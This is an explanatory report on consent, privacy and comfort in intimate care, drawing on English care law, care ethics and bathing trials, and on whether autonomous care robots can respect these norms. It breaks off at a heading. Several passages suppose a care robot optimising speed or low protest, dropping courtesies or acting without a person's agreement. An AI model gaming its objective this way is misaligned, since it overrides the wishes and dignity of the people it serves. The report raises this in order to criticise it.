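# Permission, privacy and comfort in care work, and whether an autonomous carer can be made to respect them

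## What does a carer do besides the task itself?

Intimate care is help with washing, dressing, using the toilet, eating or moving that involves touching another person's body or exposing it. Relatives, care workers and nurses give it to people who are old, ill or disabled, and for roughly two decades engineers have been building machines to take over parts of the work. In this report, "carer" means whoever gives the help, human or machine. A competent carer does many things that descriptions of the job don't mention, such as asking before touching or shielding the body from view. A machine that does the same work has to be made to do these things too.

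### Getting dressed with a stiff shoulder

In an invented but ordinary case, Mrs Hall is 81, lives alone and has a right shoulder so stiff that she cannot change out of her nightdress without help. At half past seven her carer knocks on the bedroom door, waits for an answer and goes in. The carer asks whether now is a good time to change, closes the curtains, notices that the room is cold and switches on the heater. She says that she will take the left arm out first, and lays a towel over Mrs Hall's chest as the nightdress comes off. Then she slips the right sleeve of a clean blouse over Mrs Hall's hand and starts to draw it up the arm. Mrs Hall winces when it reaches her elbow. The carer stops, lowers the arm a little and asks if it hurts. When Mrs Hall nods, the carer goes on more slowly, then brings the blouse round the back and guides the left arm in. She leaves the buttons to Mrs Hall,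 who can do them herself, though it takes her a couple of minutes.

Six movements in that episode get Mrs Hall into the blouse: taking off the nightdress, drawing a sleeve over her hand, putting her arm through it, bringing the cloth round her back, putting her second arm in, and doing up the buttons. The carer took each of the other steps for the sake of permission, privacy or comfort, often two of them at once, though someone timing the task would count nearly all of those steps as delay.

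| What the carer does | Chiefly serves | Also serves |
|---|---|---|
| Knocks and waits | Privacy | Permission: Mrs Hall can send her away |
| Asks whether now is a good time | Permission | |
| Closes the curtains | Privacy | |
| Checks the temperature | Comfort | |
| Says what comes next | Permission | Comfort: an expected movement startles less |
| Lays a towel over bare skin | Privacy | Comfort: the towel is warm |
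| Pauses at the wince | Comfort | Permission: the wince may be a refusal |
| Leaves the buttons to Mrs Hall | Permission | Privacy: fewer hands on her body |

The buttons fit a little awkwardly in the table because nobody asks a question about them. They belong with permission because Mrs Hall has not agreed to help she does not need. The most important overlap is at the wince, which could be a sign of pain or a refusal. A carer who took it only as a sign of pain would change the angle of the arm and carry on, but if it was a refusal, carrying on is wrong at any angle. Stopping to ask covers both possibilities, which is probably why good carers do it without first working out which it is.

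Each of the three headings covers some distinctions that a human carer rarely needs to spell out. Consent is permission from a person who has the capacity to decide and knows what the carer proposes. Capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh information about a particular decision and to communicate a choice. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. *Privacy and Dignity*, Health Education England's induction workbook for care workers, notes that someone may be able to choose what to wear but not to decide about money or medical matters. Assent and dissent are agreement and refusal shown in words or behaviour, whether or not the person has capacity. Mrs Hall's nod is both assent and consent, because she knows what is coming and can weigh it up. The same nod from a man who no longer understands what the carer is about to do would be only assent.

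Physical privacy is control over who sees, touches or comes near one's body and room, and informational privacy is control over who obtains data about oneself. The curtains and the towel protect Mrs Hall's physical privacy. With a human carer, her informational privacy depends mostly on discretion (the workbook warns staff against discussing people where others might overhear), but it becomes a concern as soon as a carer with cameras enters the room. Carers use instrumental touch to do a task, such as guiding an elbow into a sleeve, and affective touch to comfort or show feeling, such as resting a hand on Mrs Hall's for a second after the wince.

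All the steps in the table follow tacit norms, which are standards that competent carers keep, and expect each other to keep, without anyone stating them in the task. "Help Mrs Hall get dressed" doesn't mention curtains or towels. A training manual may state these norms, but they are tacit because the person giving the instruction leaves them out and relies on the carer to supply them.

### A robot that dresses people

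When dressing someone, a human carer naturally considers asking permission before going ahead, closing the curtains first and making sure the temperature is comfortable. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the University of York, gives these as examples of norms that a care robot would need too, and calls them "constitutive of, and implied in, the job of caring". If something is constitutive of an activity, leaving it out means doing a different activity rather than doing the same one worse. That is a strong claim to make about closing the curtains, and people can reasonably dispute it. The paper adds two practical reasons for these norms: carers who follow them get the task done more effectively in the long run, and people trust them more. Both sound right, though the passage cites no study for either.

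Townsend and colleagues apply their proposal to an imagined robot that dresses a person at home. Its arms pick up clothing and handle it close to the body, while several cameras track the person's posture and the path of each limb. It talks, understands spoken commands and has a touch screen. The person wears a smart watch that supplies biometric readings and detects falls. Because the robot also monitors how the person is doing, its software checks their voice and face for distress. It can sense the state of the room and control the home automation system, and it contacts a remote support team when it needs a human. The entry for the same machine in an online collection of cases, Normative Requirements Repository's *DressAssist (Assisted-Care Dressing)*, adds medication reminders, companionship and the ability to recognise non-verbal commands.

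In principle, this equipment covers most of Mrs Hall's morning. The robot could ask its questions aloud, turn up the heating and close the curtains if they have a motor, and its cameras might detect the wince. The paper describes its aim as a proof of concept that leaves many questions of feasibility aside, so the list of sensors is little evidence of how well any of this would work on a real person. The list does show that the hardware for these courtesies is fairly modest, since a microphone, a thermostat and a curtain motor are easier to obtain than an arm that can guide a stiff elbow through a sleeve.

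### What England requires of human carers

Human carers in England keep these norms partly because the law requires it. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care there, publishes the law with its own guidance. Under regulation 10, set out in CQC's *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*, a provider must treat people with dignity and respect, which includes ensuring their privacy and supporting their independence. Under the guidance, staff must ensure people have privacy when they wash, bathe or use the toilet, and providers must make every reasonable effort to respect preferences about who gives intimate care, such as a request for staff of a particular sex. The duty of privacy still applies when the person is asleep, unconscious or without capacity, so even someone who will never know the door was open is entitled to have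 it closed.

CQC's *Regulation 11*, which covers consent, allows care and treatment only with the consent of the person concerned or of someone who may lawfully act for them. It refers providers to the Mental Capacity Act 2005 when a person of 16 or over lacks the capacity to consent. The guidance treats consent as a process that lasts as long as the care, so the person may withdraw it at any point and staff must respect that. People can consent without words, for example by rolling up a sleeve for a blood pressure reading or holding out a hand after an offer of help to move. By that standard, Mrs Hall consents several times in one morning, mostly without speaking.

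CQC can prosecute a provider for breaching the regulation on consent without first serving a warning notice. It cannot prosecute for a breach of the regulation on dignity and respect, but it can take other regulatory action. It must refuse to register a provider that cannot satisfy it that it will comply with both regulations. These duties fall on the organisation that provides the care, so a care company that sent a machine to dress Mrs Hall would presumably owe her the same duties it owes her now.

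Induction training teaches care workers to follow the law as a matter of habit. Skills for Health's *Care Certificate standards* (2025) cover workers without a professional registration, such as care assistants and home care workers, and many of the standards require learners to demonstrate the conduct as well as describe it. The examples for privacy and dignity include knocking before entering a room, getting permission before entering someone's personal space, positioning doors, screens or curtains correctly, and not exposing any part of the body that the person would not want others to see. Another standard requires workers to deal with temperature, lighting, noise and smells that cause discomfort, and to recognise pain from non-verbal signs or a change in behaviour. Learners must also show that they can support people in taking an active part in their own care, as with Mrs Hall's buttons.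 The older Health Education England workbook is more direct and tells staff always to ask before touching a person in any way.

So nearly everything in the episode is already in writing, but the written standards rely heavily on the reader's knowledge and judgment. They call for curtains in "the correct position" without specifying it, because no trainee needs to be told. They also call for privacy in line with the person's needs and preferences, and leave the worker to find out what those are. An engineer who copied the standards into a robot's instructions would find gaps in both places.

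### Machines in intimate care in late 2026

Most machines now on offer for intimate care do only one task. *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled*, a Korea Times article that the newspaper says it produced using generative AI, describes a showcase in Seoul where developers presented a capsule-style shower chair for people who cannot leave their beds, a unit that deals with excretion automatically, a portable feeding device, and a sliding transfer system for small rooms. A showcase proves that a device exists, but provides little evidence about daily use. 韩 (2026) provides a little more in *智能机器人进入如厕照护现场 杭州养老机构试水“有尊严的照护”*, which describes a toileting robot in Hangzhou that went on sale on 24 November. One woman no longer has to walk her mother, who is in her nineties, to the toilet at night, but she still helps her up and onto the machine. The manufacturer says the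 robot saves almost 138 minutes of care work a day for a person who needs help with the toilet round the clock, but nobody independent appears to have checked this figure.

Robots that handle the whole body are much further from use in the bedroom. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？*, reports a laboratory demonstration by AIREC, a wheeled humanoid from Waseda University and partners in Edinburgh and Abu Dhabi. Without human help, it lifted a clothed medical dummy from a bed, turned and set it down in a wheelchair. The dummy was 155 centimetres tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and its wrists and knees were loosely fastened to make it easier to control. The robot's shoulder joints are too weak to lift a person of about 50 kilograms or more. The portal takes these limits from the paper behind the demonstration, *Into My Arms* (2026).

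The engineers trained the lift in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. The robot then carried out the movement "open loop", meaning that it did not use its sensors to correct the movement as it went, so it could not have responded to a wince like Mrs Hall's even if the dummy had been able to flinch. 凤凰网 also mentions humanoids from a Shenzhen company with a much longer list of functions, including help with toileting, bathing, feeding and dressing, but the list is weak evidence that they can do these things unaided.

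The robots that move around in people's homes mostly don't touch the residents. In New Hampshire, a university laboratory runs a wheeled robot in the flat of a couple with disabilities, one of whom has dementia. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes it reminding the husband to eat and drink and leading him through exercises on its screen. The robot never touches him during the exercises, but it does ask a kind of permission before starting them: "Do you want to exercise now? Please answer yes or no".

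So far, humanoid robots in homes are for housework. People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) reports that a Wuhan company announced it would place 100 of them in ordinary households on free trial. The American firm Figure says its robots finished 56% of attempts at chores like folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not trained in, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Making a bed with a person in it is a different task. HK01's *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1！倒水手震頻繁 專家:距離實用仍遠* describes a humanoid on test in a Tokyo care home that could follow spoken instructions and hand things over, but its arm shook and it kept spilling when it tried to pour from a jug. South Korea's government is also cautious. It plans to put mobile care robots into homes from 2030 for company, health monitoring and spotting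 risks, while keeping human carers at the centre of services that need a personal touch, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (2026).

### Why the instruction is not enough

An autonomous carer is a machine that performs intimate care and decides when and how to act, without a human directing each step. None of the machines above has been shown to do this. The toileting robot and the shower chair each perform one intimate task, but a human decides when to use them and is usually standing next to them. The New Hampshire robot starts conversations on its own but does no intimate care. A single-task device can do without norms of permission, privacy and comfort when a human is there to follow them. The daughter in Hangzhou, for example, can knock, close the door and notice that her mother is cold. If no human is in the room, nobody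 does these things unless the machine does.

Suppose engineers solve the problems of strength and dexterity and tell a robot to dress Mrs Hall. The robot needs a test of success, and the obvious one is that the blouse ends up on her body without the robot's arms pressing too hard. Closing the curtains and warming the room make no difference to that test. Other steps count against the robot if speed is part of the score: every question takes time, a towel blocks the cameras' view of the limb they are tracking, and waiting for an 81-year-old to do up her own buttons is the slowest part of the morning. As a machine got better at the task as stated, it would tend to drop the conduct in the table, without any malice or malfunction. A human carer given the same instruction knows to do these things from her training, from having been undressed in front of strangers herself, and from watching Mrs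 Hall's face.

A robot that learned from recordings of human carers might pick up some of these steps without anyone listing them, but it would also pick up the carers' shortcuts. Townsend and colleagues (2022) preferred to have people write the norms down as rules, separate from the functional requirements, which cover what the robot does and in what order. They call these SLEEC rules because they are based on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

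## Are permission, privacy and comfort part of care, or additions to it?

An engineer deciding how much Mrs Hall's curtains matter needs to know why they matter. Townsend and colleagues say in the same passage that considerations like these are part of what caring is, and that respecting them also makes care more effective and builds trust.

On the constitutive reading, permission, privacy and comfort are part of care, so someone who washes Mrs Hall with no regard for them is cleaning her, not caring for her. On the instrumental reading, these norms matter because of their results: a person who has agreed to a wash, feels warm and knows that nobody can see in will resist less and trust the carer more. Evidence could overturn the instrumental reading. If people turned out to be just as calm when nobody asked their permission, that reason for asking would disappear, but the constitutive reason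 would remain. Both readings can be true, but they differ on what an engineer should make the carer do when following the norms brings no benefit.

### Rules that guide and rules that define

John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), contrasted two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule records what has worked in past cases, and anyone who can see that it won't work this time may set it aside. On the practice view, rules set up an activity and come before any particular instance of it. Rawls used the example of baseball, where running across a field counts as stealing a base only because the rules of the game make it so.

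John Searle made a similar distinction in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern behaviour that would go on without them, as etiquette governs dealings people would have anyway. Constitutive rules, such as those of chess, create the behaviour they govern and typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C".

By Searle's test, the norms governing most of what Mrs Hall's carer does look regulative. People washed and dressed each other long before anyone wrote a care standard, and a carer can put someone's arm into a sleeve without asking. Only the description "caring for Mrs Hall" might depend on the norms. In Searle's form, the constitutive claim would be that drawing a sleeve up her arm, with her agreement, out of sight of the street and at a pace she can bear, counts as caring for her. On that claim, a carer who didn't meet those conditions would still be dressing her, but not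 caring for her.

The rules of care are looser than those of chess, though. A player who moves a rook diagonally is no longer playing chess, but a carer who forgets to draw the curtains one morning is still giving care. People talk naturally about rough or undignified care, and England's regulator can act against a provider over undignified care without denying that it was care. So the constitutive claim is false if it covers every courtesy on every occasion.

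A weaker claim still holds, which is that care requires regard for the person's permission, privacy and comfort. Someone who never considers whether Mrs Hall minds, whether others can see her or whether she is in pain is not caring for her, while someone who considers these things but makes mistakes is caring for her badly. On this view, the knock and the towel are the usual ways of acting on that regard, and they can vary between households. This claim fits the wording of Townsend and colleagues, who call considerations "constitutive", not acts.

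They extend the claim to most interactions between people, which makes it easier to accept but less informative about care. A tailor, for example, asks before measuring someone's chest, but asking isn't what makes the work tailoring. Showing that the norms belong to care in particular requires an account of care that explains why they do.

### What the person cared for contributes

Care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on each other, offers several such accounts. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), the American political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and the other person receiving the care. She matched each phase with a quality. For receiving, it is responsiveness: the carer learns from the person's reaction whether the care has met the need, and adjusts. When Mrs Hall winces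 and her carer stops, this last phase is happening during the work. On Tronto's account, a carer who drew the sleeve up without looking at her face would have done the work but not completed the care.

In *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), the German Ethics Council, which advises the German government and parliament, adopts Tronto's idea of responsive care receiving. It divides good care into two main tasks: preserving or restoring the functions people need to manage their everyday lives, such as moving, eating and keeping clean, and doing so within a relationship. In the council's view, research can establish that a technique works in general, but a carer can learn whether it suits a particular person only from that person's immediate response. Even moving someone from bed to wheelchair has a social and emotional side, because the carer explains, calms and reassures while lifting.

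The council's position on machines is mixed. It accepts that some people would rather manage with technical help than have another person in the room, and that a carer's absence during intimate hygiene can be a relief. A lifting robot might also let the human carer pay more attention to the person. But the council rejects machines that replace the relationship between the carer and the person cared for. It avoids the term "nursing robot" for that reason, and holds that only persons can be subjects of moral action. If care by definition happens between persons, a robot can contribute to good care but cannot give it.

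Eva Feder Kittay, an American philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *Learning from My Daughter* (2019) that care requires more than a response from the recipient. It is complete only when the person it is meant for takes it up as care. Help that someone rejects may be well meant and skilful but still not become care. This makes permission nearly central to care, though a person can take up care without saying so. One difficulty is that success then depends partly on the recipient. If Mrs Hall turns away a patient and gentle carer at the door, the carer has not, on this view, completed any care that morning. This is less strange than it sounds, since a teacher whose pupil learns nothing has also only tried to teach, and it doesn't mean the carer did anything wrong.

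Aimee van Wynsberghe applied Tronto's scheme to robots in *Designing Robots for Care* (2013). She proposed that designers start with a particular care practice, identify how attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness appear in it, and then ask how a given robot would affect each of them. In one of her cases, lifting, a robot that works by itself may spare a nurse's back, but it also removes a chance for nurse and patient to look at each other and build trust. An exoskeleton, a powered frame that the nurse wears, gives her the strength to lift and keeps her with the patient. Both designs get the person out of bed, so counting only completed transfers would miss this difference.

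In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Tom Sorell and Heather Draper (2014) examined a home companion robot built to fetch things, give reminders and keep an older person company. They call a thing "present" if having it nearby makes a person no longer feel alone. A cuddly toy probably has this effect on a child, whereas a familiar bed probably doesn't. A robot can be present in this sense, and older people who spent a short time with this one in an experimental home suggested that it was. But Sorell and Draper argue that presence is "far from sufficient" for being a carer, because a machine can be present without doing anything that the person wants or needs.

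To fill the gap they list six values for the design of such a robot:

- autonomy: being able to set one's own goals and choose the means
- independence: being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources
- enablement: having the means to realise one's choices
- safety: being able to avoid pain and harm
- privacy: being able to act on one's choices unobserved
- social connectedness: having contact with friends, family and strangers of one's choosing

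Sorell and Draper normally rank autonomy above the other values. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use a walking frame, the robot should let her, and she should be able to switch its reminders off. They have in mind frail people with the capacity to decide for themselves, so the ranking doesn't automatically apply to someone with dementia.

These accounts don't support the three norms equally. Permission has the strongest support, because Kittay makes the recipient's uptake part of care and Sorell and Draper put her choices first. Tronto and the German Ethics Council also give comfort strong support, since they expect a carer to notice responses such as a wince. The support for letting Mrs Hall do up her own buttons is more practical, since the council warns that carers who take over as many activities as possible make it much harder for a person to keep or regain her independence.

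Privacy is harder to count as part of care. Sorell and Draper defend it mostly as a support for autonomy, because people who are unobserved can find out their own limits and plan around them. That justifies not watching Mrs Hall practise with her buttons, but it can't explain why an unconscious person is entitled to a closed door, as the English guidance says she is. For privacy, the German Ethics Council draws on a German charter of rights for people in long-term care, which calls for respect for their intimate space and sense of modesty. Such a right applies to anyone who comes near them, including a plumber, so privacy looks more like a limit on how people may give care than part of care itself.

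### The emergency objection

A paramedic who finds Mrs Hall unconscious on the floor cuts her nightdress open without asking, perhaps while neighbours watch from the hall. The paramedic is plainly caring for her, but with no permission, no privacy and very little comfort. The objection is that if this is still care, none of the three can be part of what caring is.

The usual reply is that a norm can belong to an activity and still yield to a stronger reason. Townsend and colleagues treat the norms behind their rules as *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of an action but can be outweighed. A norm that has been outweighed still affects what the worker does. The paramedic pulls a blanket over Mrs Hall as soon as she can, asks the neighbours to step back, and explains what she is doing if Mrs Hall begins to come round. A worker who gave privacy no weight would do none of this, because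 she would see nothing to put right once she had access to the chest. Sorell and Draper also let autonomy yield. They think their robot should refuse an order to drop its user over a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether the person was competent to give such an order, but they still treat autonomy as the leading value in ordinary circumstances.

The reply works, but it weakens the constitutive reading, because it again makes care depend on the carer's regard for the person and not on any act an observer could check. A paramedic might cut through clothing to reach a failing heart, and someone else might make the same cut because buttons are slow, but only the paramedic would be caring. With a human being, we can usually tell the reason from what happens next. For a machine, "regard" has to mean something about how its decisions depend on the person's permission, exposure and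 pain. Whether a carer must also feel anything is a separate question, but an engineer can build this dependence and test it by removing the emergency and seeing whether the robot still reaches for the scissors.

### Where a designer can put a norm

One way to build in a norm such as asking first is to make it a term in the robot's score, to be traded off against other terms. Suppose a dressing robot loses one point for every second it takes, and 30 points if it starts without a yes. If Mrs Hall takes 20 seconds to answer, the robot scores better by asking and waiting, but if she is sleepy and would need 40, it scores better by starting without her agreement. Raising the penalty to 300 points makes this rarer, but the robot will still score better by starting without her agreement whenever she would need more than 300 seconds. This arrangement suits the instrumental reading quite well, since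 on that reading there is no point in a courtesy whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

A designer can instead make permission a constraint on the task, so that the robot must wait for a yes before putting on a sleeve, however long that takes. But without exceptions, the robot, unlike a paramedic, would leave an unconscious woman untouched on the floor, so somebody has to write the exceptions in advance. A constraint also requires only compliance, and a robot could technically comply by mumbling its question and treating any sound as a yes.

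The constitutive reading suggests a third arrangement, in which success is defined partly by respect for the norm. A robot that dressed Mrs Hall over her objection would then have failed, however neatly it dressed her, and one that left her in her nightdress because she said no would not have. A company that claimed its robot completed 95% of dressings would have to exclude those done against a refusal, and an engineer could no longer improve the robot's results by removing the step where it asks permission.

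Townsend and colleagues class their rules as non-functional requirements, alongside dependability, performance and security. A system must have these properties while it does its job, so the rules work mainly as constraints. This is a slightly odd way to classify something that is part of the job itself, but the label matters less than whether a robot could pass its tests without following the norm.

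The three norms probably play different roles in care. The robot has to trade some comfort for getting the task done, because putting on any sleeve hurts a stiff shoulder a little, and a robot that tolerated no discomfort would never dress Mrs Hall. It would still need a limit on how much pain is acceptable. Privacy works well as a constraint with a few exceptions. Of the three, permission most plausibly belongs in the definition of success, because without it there may have been no task for the robot to complete.

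### Does considerate care go better?

The instrumental reading is a claim about cause and effect, which researchers have tested most directly on bathing, where care often goes wrong. *Effect of the Bathing Without a Battle Training Intervention* (Gozalo, Prakash and colleagues, 2014) reports that between 20% and 40% of nursing-home residents with dementia hit, kick, scream or show similar distress at bath time, and that many stay upset for hours.

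Philip Sloane and colleagues published the best-known trial in 2004. According to a summary by the Commonwealth Fund, an American health foundation, it took place in nine nursing homes in Oregon and six in North Carolina. The residents had dementia and became agitated during baths. The randomised trial had three groups. According to a later review, *Continuing education interventions about person-centered care targeted for nurses*, 24 residents continued with their usual baths, and groups of 24 and 25 each received one of two new methods and later switched to the other. The review also reports that 37 nursing assistants took part.

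One method was the person-centred shower, in which staff adapted the routine to each resident's preferences and comfort. The other was the towel bath, in which the resident stays in bed under a large, warm, damp towel containing no-rinse soap. The assistant washes her through the towel, so she is never fully exposed. The researchers filmed the baths, and raters scored the recordings for aggression, agitation and discomfort.

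Gozalo and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour fell by 53% in the shower group and by 60% in the towel-bath group. It fell by 7% with usual care, which could have been chance. These figures compare each group with its own earlier baths. *Dementia* (2017), a set of evidence tables from NICE, the institute that writes clinical guidelines for England, uses a stricter test and compares the new methods with usual care. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

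| Difference from usual bathing | Person-centred shower | Towel bath |
|---|---|---|
| All aggressive acts per 15 minutes | 0.94 fewer (0.13 to 1.75 fewer) | 1.08 fewer (0.30 to 1.86 fewer) |
| Hitting, biting, kicking, throwing or spitting per 15 minutes | 0.33 fewer (0.73 fewer to 0.07 more) | 0.16 fewer (0.48 fewer to 0.16 more) |
| Share of bath time with agitation or aggression, in percentage points | 8.9 lower (23.4 lower to 5.6 higher) | 11.2 lower (23.9 lower to 1.5 higher) |
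| Mean discomfort score | 0.31 lower (0.08 to 0.54 lower) | 0.56 lower (0.29 to 0.83 lower) |

Both methods reduced aggression and discomfort. Most of the fall in aggression came from less grabbing and fewer attempted blows. For actual hitting, biting and kicking, and for the time residents spent agitated, the intervals include no effect, which is not surprising with about 25 people in each group. NICE rated the evidence on aggression and discomfort as moderate in quality and the rest as low. It marked the trial down because it found no information on residents who dropped out. Raters could also almost certainly tell a towel bath from a shower, so their ratings of the towel bath were probably not blind.

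The gentler shower took about three minutes longer on average than before, while the towel bath took no longer than usual. Neither method left more of the body unwashed. Three minutes is not much for one resident, but an assistant who had to shower eight before breakfast would need about 24 more minutes.

The methods became a training programme called Bathing Without a Battle, and Gozalo and colleagues tested whether it worked when ordinary nursing homes taught it to their own staff. They observed 240 residents in six homes in New York State between 2009 and 2011. Three homes trained their assistants first, and the other three served as a comparison until their own assistants were trained. Observers used handheld computers to record which kinds of behaviour occurred in each 30 seconds of a bath.

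The effects were smaller than in the earlier trial. The share of bath time with any verbal or physical agitation or aggression fell by 18.6%, and verbal behaviour alone by 17.8%. Among the 116 residents observed in all three rounds, physical aggression fell from 5.1% of bath time to 3.4%, which may have been due to chance. Some of the difference between the trials is to be expected, because these residents didn't need to have a history of agitation and the homes did the teaching themselves.

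The average bath shortened from 9.4 minutes to 7.9, so considerate bathing doesn't always take longer. Bed baths rose from 11% to 28% of residents' baths, and showers fell from 69% to 57%. Among the 101 residents with complete records, the number taking antipsychotic drugs fell from 29 to 20. According to the paper's disclosure statement, Sloane, a co-author, is a co-principal of a company that receives royalties for coordinating distribution of the training materials. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, but an independent repetition would be useful.

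Broader reviews are less encouraging. *Effects of person-centered care at the organisational-level for people with dementia* (2019) pooled eight studies of homes that had adopted person-centred care throughout the home. Agitation fell on average, but the interval around that average ran from a large improvement to a slight worsening, and the results varied so much that the average means little. Five studies with a low risk of bias showed a benefit. A different set of five, chosen because their results were consistent, showed practically none among 1,043 people. So a specific change to one task, such as washing someone under a warm towel, has better support than a general policy of considerate care.

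### The way carers talk

A carer can ask permission in a way that takes the answer for granted, and how carers speak seems to affect how people respond. Kristine Williams and colleagues studied elderspeak, the sing-song, over-familiar talk that adults use with small children and sometimes with old people ("Are we ready for our bath, sweetie?"). In *Elderspeak Communication* (2009), they analysed 80 video recordings of care with 20 nursing-home residents who had dementia, coding what the staff said and how the resident behaved next. The estimated probability that the resident would resist was 0.55 after elderspeak and 0.26 after normal adult talk.

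The gap is large for such a small change in manner, but nobody assigned staff to one way of talking or the other. An assistant may slip into elderspeak because the resident is already tense, and residents with more severe dementia may both attract more elderspeak and resist care more often. The finding fits the instrumental reading, and a robot's designers could act on it easily, since a synthetic voice won't call people "sweetie" unless somebody makes it do so.

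### What the bathing studies cannot separate

None of this work isolates the effect of permission, privacy or comfort. The towel bath protects privacy by keeping the body covered, and provides comfort by keeping it warm. It also removes the trip to the shower room, the noise and the spray of water, and staff learned new ways of speaking at the same time. Any of these changes might have produced most of the benefit. Reviews can't separate the effects either. For example, *Person-centered non-pharmacological interventions for agitation in dementia* (2026) includes any intervention tailored to at least one characteristic of the person, so it groups individualised music with robotic pets. To separate the effects of permission, privacy and comfort, a trial would have to vary them one at a time. For example, everyone could get the same warm towel bath, with staff asking permission at each step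 for only half of them.

Townsend and colleagues expect considerate carers to earn more trust, but the bathing trials did not measure trust either. They measured aggression, agitation and discomfort, which are at best indirect signs of it. All the residents had dementia and all the carers were human, so the results don't directly show how Mrs Hall would respond to a robot.

The most serious problem is that the outcome measures can't show whether a resident who stayed calm during a bath had permitted it. Gozalo and colleagues counted calling for help and protesting as one form of agitated behaviour, and the share of bath time that residents spent on it fell by 15%. Some residents may have protested less because staff had begun to respect their wishes, and others because staff had become better at getting round them.

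Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026), in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, make this criticism of the programme's training video, which went out to more than 15,000 American nursing homes. From an analysis of its language, they conclude that the video treats cleanliness as a fixed goal and refusals as problems of technique. In one scene a resident says that she doesn't want a bath. The assistant answers that they'll give her a "wash up" instead, and the narrator praises the assistant's skill. Residents may refuse a bath, but they may not refuse to be cleaned. The evidence for gentle bathing also came partly from films of people with dementia in the bath, and Morris and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the original trials for failing to protect residents' privacy and obtain their informed consent.

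The criticism has limits. Morris and colleagues accept that staff will sometimes have to weigh a refusal against infection or damaged skin, and they studied the video's wording, not its effect on residents. The programme also teaches carers to stop. Bathing Without Battle's *Bathing Techniques* describes an assistant, Margaret, and a resident, Grace, who has had a rough, agitated night. Margaret washes what she can reach while Grace sits dressed in her wheelchair, instead of insisting on the usual bath, and talks gently about Grace's favourite subjects. She reaches inside Grace's dress to wash her underarms, breasts and genital area, and stops when Grace starts to get upset.

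By the measures in the trials, this is a good result, with no blows, little distress and the most important areas clean. Yet the account never mentions Margaret asking permission, and the pleasant conversation may have kept Grace from noticing where the washcloth was going. Training a robot to minimise protest when it bathes people would encourage it to copy the conversation but not to ask permission, since asking gives people the chance to say no.

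## When does a yes count as permission, and what if the person cannot give one?

Grace, or someone acting for her, had presumably agreed that staff at her nursing home would wash her. That agreement is little evidence that she wanted a wash after a bad night, and even weaker evidence that she wanted Margaret's hand inside her dress.

People give permission for care at several levels. Mrs Hall agreed to a care plan when she told the care company that she wanted help dressing every morning. She agrees to this morning's help when she tells her carer that now is a good time. She agrees to a particular touch when she holds out her left arm, usually without a word. If she pulls back her right arm, her care plan still stands and she probably still wants the blouse. The plan also doesn't oblige her to get dressed on a day when she would rather stay in her nightdress. The carer has to go by her latest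 answer about what the carer is about to do.

Different people may also decide different parts of the care. According to HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, a page in an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, consent is rarely a single event and is often spread across time and people. The page is mainly about data, but the point applies to washing too. A daughter might arrange the care plan and a company might choose the robot, leaving Mrs Hall to decide only whether to hold out her arm.

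### Knowledge, freedom and capacity

A yes counts as permission if the person knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse and has the capacity to decide.

Before agreeing to a wash, a person needs to know which part of her body the carer will touch, whether it might hurt and who will be able to see her. A familiar carer following the usual routine hardly needs to explain any of this. With a robot, she may not be able to see that a human can take over from another building. Her consent to being washed by the robot does not cover being watched by a stranger. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) expect a care robot, in normal circumstances, to ask for consent before it calls in a human operator.

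A person is free to refuse help if she loses nothing by refusing except the help itself. If Mrs Hall turns down help with her blouse, she stays in her nightdress, which is fair. But if the carer also sulks for the rest of the visit, Mrs Hall's yes tomorrow will count for less as permission, because she may be agreeing only to avoid more sulking.

Withdrawing permission is much simpler than giving it. The person receiving care can say stop, pull away or go stiff, and doesn't have to give a reason.

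### When the person lacks capacity

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, requires carers to assume that a person has the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes that he lacks it. His age, his diagnosis or an unwise choice is not enough on its own to establish this, and carers must first take all practicable steps to help him decide. If he still can't decide, he lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of his mind or brain.

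Capacity depends on the time as well as the decision. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, loss of capacity may be partial, temporary or fluctuating. The person also needs to retain the relevant information only briefly, so a man who will forget his nine o'clock wash by lunchtime may still be able to agree to it at the time.

If he lacks capacity, whatever the carer does for him must be in his best interests. She must also consider whether something less restrictive of his rights and freedom would work as well. "Best interests" covers more than his health. The carer has to encourage him to take part, consider his past and present wishes and feelings, and consult the people who look after him where practicable. His present feelings matter a good deal in washing, because he may hate a cold flannel even if he cannot weigh the risk of a sore.

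Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a carer who acts without a person's consent if she has taken reasonable steps to find out whether he has capacity, and reasonably believes that he lacks it and that the act is in his best interests. The official commentary on the section mentions battery, roughly unlawful touching, among the claims it protects her from.

Section 6 limits this protection when she restrains him, which means using or threatening force to do something he resists, or restricting his movement whether he resists or not. She must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Even minor acts can count as restraint. The commentary on section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives putting a seat belt on someone as an example. Holding a man's wrist for two seconds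 to wash him would also be restraint.

### Process consent

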